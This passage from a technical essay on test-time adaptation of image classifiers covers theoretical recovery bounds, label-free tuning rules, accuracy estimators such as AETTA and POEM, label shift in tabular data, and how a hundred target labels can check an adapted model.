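*Recovery complexity* is the number of batches after a shift until the chance that the model's excess loss exceeds $\varepsilon$ falls to $\delta$ or below and stays there. With perfect alignment ($\zeta=0$), any method that sees only noisy gradients of the proxy needs a number of batches $\tau$ of at least the order of

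$$\frac{C}{B\,\alpha^2\,\varepsilon}$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ grows when consecutive images resemble each other. Halving $\alpha$ quadruples the minimum time, and doubling the batch size halves it. Ordinary gradient descent matches this up to a logarithmic factor, if $\zeta$ is small enough and the losses are well behaved.

Zhou and colleagues call a stream *learnable* if some method keeps the average probability of exceeding $\varepsilon$ below a chosen level $\rho$. For a stream of $T$ batches with $K$ shifts, they prove that

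$$\rho\le\delta+\frac{(K+1)\,\tau}{T}$$

With nine shifts in 1,000 batches, a recovery time of 20 batches and $\delta=5\%$, the loss would be too high at most 25% of the time. The theorem also limits how far the distribution can move in one step, and $\varepsilon$ must be large enough to allow for that movement.

The recovery guarantee defines excess loss relative to the nearby model that minimises the *proxy*, not the most accurate model. If minimising entropy produces a pure colour classifier, a method could therefore recover completely and still be wrong on 90% of the images in the shape world. There may also be no nearby model that minimises entropy. In the two-feature duck example, entropy can keep falling as the background weight grows.

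Unlabelled data also can't show whether the entropy gradient $\nabla\psi$ is aligned with the loss gradient $\nabla\ell$. If the duck classifier has a weight of 1 on shape and 2 on background, and all four combinations of shape and background are equally common, then $\nabla\psi\cdot\nabla\ell / \|\nabla\ell\|^2$ is −0.26 when the true label follows shape and +0.80 when it follows background. The model, the images and the entropy gradient are the same in both cases.

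Zhou and colleagues used true labels to measure this ratio for Tent. The average ratio was positive on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, and Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions of each. When they clustered ImageNet-C images strongly by class, the ratio fell to −0.028 and accuracy dropped by 12.65 points. In these tests, the ratio's sign indicated whether accuracy would rise or fall, but its size was less informative about the amount, because CIFAR-10-C had the smallest ratio of the three datasets and the largest gain.

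The theory allows both label shift and correlation shift if its assumptions hold. The experiments test only corruptions and class clustering, so they don't show whether those assumptions hold for a lasting change in class frequencies or for a spurious feature.

### Are real shifts this awkward?

Real shifts aren't designed to defeat a classifier. Blurring a picture of a duck, for example, doesn't make it a picture of a crow, and Ben-David and colleagues note that adaptation clearly works in practice. Garg and colleagues support the same point with an experiment. Their method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. It then uses the share of target images above the same threshold to predict target accuracy. Across synthetic corruptions, newly collected photographs and new subpopulations, its estimates were two to four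 times as accurate as those of earlier methods, even though their theorem implies that the method must fail on some shifts.

The impossibility results don't rule out methods that make reasonable assumptions, but the assumptions have to fit the shift. Assuming a stable $p(x\mid y)$ doesn't help with the coloured digits, because the assumption is false in both worlds. Label 0 goes from always green to mostly red in one, and from always a low digit to mostly a high one in the other. Assuming gradual change doesn't help either, because the share of disputed images could rise from 0% to 90% one percentage point at a time and the two unlabelled streams would still be identical.

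The right correction depends on whether the label still follows shape or colour as it did in training. In ColoredMNIST, shape and colour agree on 70% of the images in the second training set and 30% in the test set. If shape still matches the label 75% of the time, colour must now match it 10% of the time. If colour still matches the label 90% of the time, shape must now match it 25% of the time. The unlabelled images fit both assumptions equally well, so we can use them to calculate the size of the change under either assumption, but not to test which one is correct.

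Evidence for the assumption has to come from outside the unlabelled data. ColoredMNIST's two training sets provide some, because colour matches the label more often in one than in the other, while shape matches it equally often in both. Shape therefore looks more stable, though this doesn't prove it will stay so in the target. Knowledge of the task can be stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues describe chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect drains. A doctor knows that a patient without a drain can still have a collapsed lung.

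Target labels provide the most direct test. When an image's shape and colour suggest different labels, the true label matches the shape 96% of the time in the original ColoredMNIST test set and 4% of the time in the twin with flipped labels. A single label from such an image would therefore be enough to identify the correct test set 96% of the time.

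## What does the gap mean for relying on deployed models?

The operator of a deployed model usually has no target labels, but must still decide whether to adapt it and which method and settings to use. Zhao and colleagues tuned with an oracle that had those labels, so the operator should expect worse results than their benchmark suggests.

### Tuning without labels

Cygert and colleagues measured how much worse. They ran seven adaptation methods on corrupted CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images, on two collections with changes of style, and on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. For each method with settings to tune, they tried 8 or 16 combinations and compared five rules for choosing one without target labels:

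- **Source accuracy** picks the settings whose adapted model does best on labelled source images.
- **Cross-dataset accuracy** picks the settings that worked best on a different benchmark.
- **Entropy** picks the settings that give the most confident predictions.
- **Consistency** picks the settings whose predictions change least when software alters the images.
- **Neighbourhood density** picks the settings under which images with similar predictions lie close together in feature space.

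They also tried choosing by accuracy on 100 random target images with labels. The table shows the results for four methods on corrupted ImageNet images, where the unadapted model scored 18.0%:

| Rule | Tent | EATA | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 28.0% | 28.9% | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| Cross-dataset accuracy | 31.1% | 14.6% | 31.8% | 23.9% |
| Entropy | 1.5% | 2.0% | 33.3% | 22.6% |
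| Consistency | 29.8% | 23.4% | 3.9% | 24.4% |
| Neighbourhood density | 28.0% | 19.3% | 31.8% | 23.4% |
| 100 target labels | 30.3% | 32.3% | 31.8% | 23.6% |
| Oracle | 31.4% | 36.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% |

Selection rules do worst when they match the method's own objective. Tent and EATA lower entropy, so the settings with the lowest entropy are those that made the model collapse. AdaContrast trains for consistency, and the consistency rule likewise selects settings that make it collapse. Cygert and colleagues therefore recommend the consistency rule for entropy methods and the density rule for consistency methods. These pairings usually score a few points below the oracle.

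This advice failed on longer streams. With the test data repeated ten times, the density rule left AdaContrast with 7.4% accuracy on ImageNet-R. The cross-dataset rule, which had looked stable, left Tent with 28.7% on corrupted CIFAR-100, compared with 60.4% for the oracle. Settings that are safe for a short deployment may therefore become unsafe if the model keeps adapting for longer.

The ranking of the methods also changed when label-free rules replaced oracle tuning. EATA came second and Tent sixth under oracle tuning, but Tent beat EATA under four of the five label-free rules. MEMO rose from fourth to first or second, probably because it resets after every image, but it runs about ten times slower than the others. An operator who chooses the winner of an oracle-tuned benchmark may therefore get the method that depends most on oracle tuning.

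Only the rules that used some supervision, from either source data or a few target labels, worked consistently. With 100 target labels, the chosen settings usually scored within one point of the oracle's, although EATA lost almost four points in the table above.

None of the five datasets isolates a spurious correlation, which could make the source-accuracy rule fail badly. On ColoredMNIST, for example, the rule would select a model that uses colour over one that uses shape. The study also didn't test a lasting change in class frequencies. It did test streams ordered by class, where the gap to the oracle widened for some rules, most visibly for the consistency rule.

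Medical researchers also have difficulty choosing settings without labels. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), which covers outlining structures in medical scans, warns that entropy and consistency fluctuate so much under shift that tuning by them gives unstable results across centres. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) calls model selection an unresolved issue and uses a separate set of labelled images to choose settings, although the adaptation itself uses no labels. It also cites earlier work that labelled 300 target images for this purpose.

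### Failures that look like success

Poor settings would matter less if an operator could see the model getting worse. The most obvious signal to monitor is the model's confidence, but many of these methods directly increase it, so it may not reveal the decline.

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) tracked Tent on corrupted CIFAR-100 images as the type of corruption kept changing. Tent's accuracy fell, its confidence rose, and its predictions became concentrated in a few classes. Average confidence was a poor estimate of accuracy on these streams, off by an average of 58 percentage points for Tent and 77 for EATA, even after the researchers had softened the probabilities.

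Crowding of this kind is at least visible in the predictions. A failure in one group may leave no such trace. Suppose 5% of the reserve's pictures show ducks on grass, and adaptation lowers accuracy on them from 65% to 54% while raising accuracy on everything else by one point. Overall accuracy changes by

$$0.05\times(-11)+0.95\times 1\approx +0.4\text{ points}$$

The predicted share of waterbirds barely changes, because an 11-point drop in accuracy in a group this small changes it by about half a point. Confidence rises in every group. An operator watching these numbers would conclude that adaptation was working, as Tent's average accuracy on Waterbirds would also have suggested.

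### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

AETTA estimates the accuracy of an adapted model without labels or source data. It runs each image through the model ten more times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network each time, and counts how often the answer changes. If the model is well calibrated and the altered networks behave like independently trained ones, this disagreement rate equals the error rate.

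A collapsed model breaks the rule because it gives the same wrong answer every time. AETTA therefore increases the estimated error when the predictions crowd into a few classes. If $D$ is the disagreement rate, $E$ the entropy of the batch's average prediction and $E_{\max}$ the entropy of an even split, then

$$\text{estimated error}=\left(\frac{E}{E_{\max}}\right)^{-3}D$$

The estimates were off by 5 to 10 points on average across six adaptation methods and three sets of corrupted images, about 20 points better than the alternatives. Some cases were much worse, and the supplement to *AETTA* reports an average error of 36.9 points for one method, SoTTA, on a 50-layer network.

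Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues also used the estimates to decide when to reset the model. This raised accuracy by 11.7 points on average and worked better than resetting exactly when the corruption changed. Nearly all the gain came from rescuing Tent and EATA. Three methods that were already stable, including SAR, lost between 5 and 6 points to needless resets.

The formula assumes covariate shift and treats lopsided predictions as a sign of failure, so it should overestimate the error during a migration. Suppose the model is right 97% of the time, dropout changes 3% of its answers, and it correctly predicts that 90% of the birds are waterbirds. The entropy of a 90/10 split is 47% of the maximum, so the formula multiplies the 3% disagreement by $0.47^{-3}\approx 9.7$ and estimates an error of 29%, when the true error is 3%.

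Under correlation shift, the formula could instead overestimate accuracy. In the two-feature duck example, the model labels half of the pictures "waterbird", so the formula makes no correction. If the model relies on the background so strongly that dropout changes only 5% of its answers, the estimated accuracy is 95% and the true accuracy is 50%. The published tests use corruptions and ImageNet-R, so nobody has measured how large these errors are in practice.

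### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Engineers can also estimate a model's accuracy on the target from how often separate models agree. Two models agree when they give the same answer, right or wrong, so measuring agreement takes no labels. For many kinds of shift, target accuracy is a nearly linear function of source accuracy, after a standard rescaling, and agreement between pairs of models follows the same line. Engineers can therefore fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy.

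On some shifts the pattern is too weak to use. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that adapting the models first often restores it. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, the average error of the accuracy estimates fell from about 13 points to between 1 and 2.5. On iWildCam, a set of images from wildlife cameras in new locations, the estimates were within about 3 points with or without adaptation. The iWildCam result is encouraging for the reserve, because real cameras differ in both their backgrounds and their animals.

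The same pattern can guide tuning. If target accuracy rises with source accuracy along one line for every version of a model, the version with the best source accuracy also has the best target accuracy. Choosing Tent's settings by source accuracy lost 0.4 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.6 on Camelyon17, averaged over several settings, while choosing by entropy lost 32 points on Camelyon17. The largest loss from using source accuracy, 9.7 points, came from choosing the learning rate on ImageNet-C, where models with very small learning rates did not lie on the line.

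Kim, Sun and colleagues' explanation also shows where the method should fail. For a linear classifier and normally distributed classes, the line is exact if the shift only rescales the class averages and the spread around them, without changing their direction. In real networks, adaptation brought the features close to this condition. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the cosine similarity between source and target class averages rose from 0.69 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

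A reversed correlation changes the direction of a class's average feature vector. Suppose the background feature is 1 for water and −1 for land. If 90% of waterbirds are on water in training, their average shape and background features are (1, 0.8). If 90% are on land in the target, the averages become (1, −0.8), and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.22. Recomputing the mean and variance of each feature can't correct this. Kim, Sun and colleagues tested nine shifts, none of which isolates a spurious correlation or a change in class frequencies. Their method also needs several models and some labelled source data, though 5% of the original amount was enough.

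### A monitor that bets on entropy

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, take a different approach with POEM, which adapts only as far as the evidence of a shift suggests. Before deployment, an engineer records the entropies of the model's predictions on unlabelled source images. For each new image $j$, POEM computes $u_j$, the share of source entropies that are lower. Without a shift, $u_j$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. POEM then places an imaginary bet that it won't:

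$$S_j=S_{j-1}\,\big[1+\varepsilon_j(u_j-0.5)\big],\qquad S_0=1$$

The stake $\varepsilon_j$ lies between −2 and 2 and depends only on earlier images. If nothing has changed, the game is fair, and the probability that the wealth $S$ ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A large $S$ is therefore evidence of a shift. POEM uses the same bets to estimate what each entropy would have been in the source, and updates the normalisation layers to move the entropies back towards their old distribution. Unlike Tent's objective, this does not always favour higher confidence.

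On corrupted ImageNet images, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, three points more than EATA did. On ordinary ImageNet images, which needed no adaptation, it barely changed the model, a useful property in a method that runs all the time.

Bar and colleagues acknowledge that label shift may trigger unnecessary adaptation. Suppose waterbirds are easier to recognise, so that $u$ averages 0.4 for them and 0.6 for landbirds. An even mix averages 0.5, as it should, but the migration lowers the average to 0.42. A constant bet of $\varepsilon=-1$ would then typically multiply the wealth by 20 within about 80 pictures. POEM would respond by making the model less confident, although each kind of bird looks the same as before. In the earlier one-feature example, both classes have the same spread of entropies, so POEM would not react to the migration.

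An alarm could correctly detect a correlation shift and then trigger the wrong repair. The entropy is 0.19 for the duck on water and 0.58 for the duck on grass, so entropy rises when more of the ducks are on grass. Lowering it again would tend to make the model more confident that a duck on grass is a landbird. This remains a prediction, because Bar and colleagues tested corruptions and a dataset of household objects in different styles, not correlation shift.

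Under correlation shift and label shift, the monitor may be more useful than the adaptation method. An operator could set the monitor's alarm to pause adaptation and alert a person instead of changing the model.

### How common are the two shifts?

These weaknesses would matter little if label shift and correlation shift were rare outside benchmarks built to contain them. The clearest evidence on how common these shifts are comes from tabular data, such as medical records and loan applications.

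*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) covers 15 prediction tasks with real changes between the training and target data. Tuned tree-based models lost 6.3 points of accuracy when predicting deaths in intensive care for patients with a different type of insurance, 5.9 points when predicting hospital readmissions for patients from a different admission source, and 22.6 points when predicting repayment of home-equity loans. Across tasks and models, the accuracy gap correlated at about 0.7 with the size of the change in class frequencies, but had no clear relation to the measured changes in $p(x)$ or $p(y\mid x)$.

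Label shift therefore seems to be a large part of the problem in these data, but we can't infer from the study how often it occurs, because Gardner and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with an accuracy gap. Part of the correlation may also come from how accuracy is calculated. A test that correctly identifies 60% of ill patients and 95% of healthy ones has 91.5% accuracy when 10% of patients are ill and 81% when 40% are, although its accuracy within each group is unchanged.

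*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) emphasises changes in $p(y\mid x)$ instead, and attributes them to missing variables and hidden confounders. For example, a job title may go with a high income in one state and an average one in another, because the table omits local living costs. The paper studies 7,650 pairs of source and target places in American census data. It argues that images mostly have changes in $p(x)$, since people label the same picture consistently wherever it comes from.

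The two accounts can be reconciled more easily than it seems, because a change in class frequencies also changes $p(y\mid x)$, as the example of the silhouette during migration showed. A study can therefore classify the same shift under either name. Both accounts give a reason to doubt methods designed for degraded images, such as those taken through a smeared lens.

Standard adaptation does little for tables. Kim and colleagues, who developed AdapTable, found that Tent did not improve a neural network's balanced accuracy on any of six TableShift tasks. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the network scored 56.3% without adaptation, 55.1% with Tent, 51.1% with SAR, 50.0% with LAME and 65.9% with AdapTable's correction for class frequencies. CatBoost, a tree-based model, scored 81.4% on the same task without adaptation, so the choice of model mattered more than adaptation did.

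The finding that adaptation fails on both shifts rests mainly on image classifiers, and researchers have much less evidence about other kinds of model. They have tested CLIP on class-ordered streams, and Sun and colleagues tried their correction for spurious features on online comments, where it lowered accuracy. This work did not test the usual methods on both shifts in large language models. An operator of a language model should therefore treat the finding as a warning that adaptation could fail through the same mechanism, not as a measured failure rate.

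### When should adaptation be on?

Adaptation is well justified when an operator knows that the inputs have become distorted and has reason to think the class mix is stable, as when a hospital installs a new slide scanner. Tent reduced classification error on Camelyon17 from 34.1% to 14.4%, and going without an improvement that large also harms patients.

The case against test-time adaptation is that operators often don't know what has changed, and the benefit is easily lost. On DomainNet-126, where the images change from photographs to other styles, six of the seven methods Cygert and colleagues tested did worse than the unadapted model, even with oracle tuning. Jhawar and Wang's result on re-centring showed that small distortions may not be worth correcting either.

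A rough calculation shows how sure an operator should be. Recomputing the normalisation statistics gained 22.5 points on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images in Yu and colleagues' tests, and lost 70 points under Zhao and colleagues' most extreme label shift. If those were the only two possibilities and $p$ were the probability of corruption, adapting would pay when

$$22.5\,p>70\,(1-p),\quad\text{or}\quad p>76\%$$

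Milder label shift would lower this threshold, and a less severe corruption would raise it. The figures also come from different networks. The loss can still be so much larger than the gain that adaptation should stay off by default when the shift is unknown. An operator can turn it on once there is evidence of a distortion, and the best evidence is a small set of labels.

### What a hundred labels buy

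Suppose the wardens label 100 pictures of ducks on grass and the model gets 70 right. The 95% margin of error for a proportion $p$ from $n$ pictures is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{100}}\approx 9\text{ points}$$

The true accuracy on this group is therefore probably between 61% and 79%. That range is too wide to confirm a gain of two points, but narrow enough to rule out the 95% that a label-free estimate might have suggested. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels.

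The 100 pictures have to come from the group in question. If ducks on grass make up 5% of the stream, a random sample of 100 contains about five of them, and finding 100 would take about 2,000 labels. Wardens who suspect the background is a problem should therefore search for such pictures deliberately, which requires some idea of which group might be failing.

A random sample is better for measuring the class mix. If 90 of 100 random pictures show waterbirds, the wardens can use 90% directly in the Bayes correction, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Estimating the share this way doesn't require a confusion matrix or the assumption that each class looks the same as before, although the correction still relies on that assumption.

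Labels go further when the question is only whether the adapted model beats the frozen one. The operator can run both on the same stream and label only pictures on which they disagree, because the others can't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 10% of pictures and the wardens label 50 of these at random. With two classes, exactly one model is right each time. If the frozen model is right on 35 and the adapted model on 15, adaptation has changed overall accuracy by

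$$0.10\times\frac{15-35}{50}=-4\text{ points}$$

with a margin of about 2.5 points. Fifty labels are enough here to justify switching adaptation off. The comparison can still hide a loss in a small group, so the wardens should also check which backgrounds the disputed pictures have.

These results hold only for the period the sample covers. A sample from the migration is weak evidence about performance in winter, and an online method may have changed the model since the sample was taken. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) addresses when to use a limited number of labels during adaptation. A simple starting point is to use a few labels for regular checks and keep the rest for when an alarm goes off or the cameras move.
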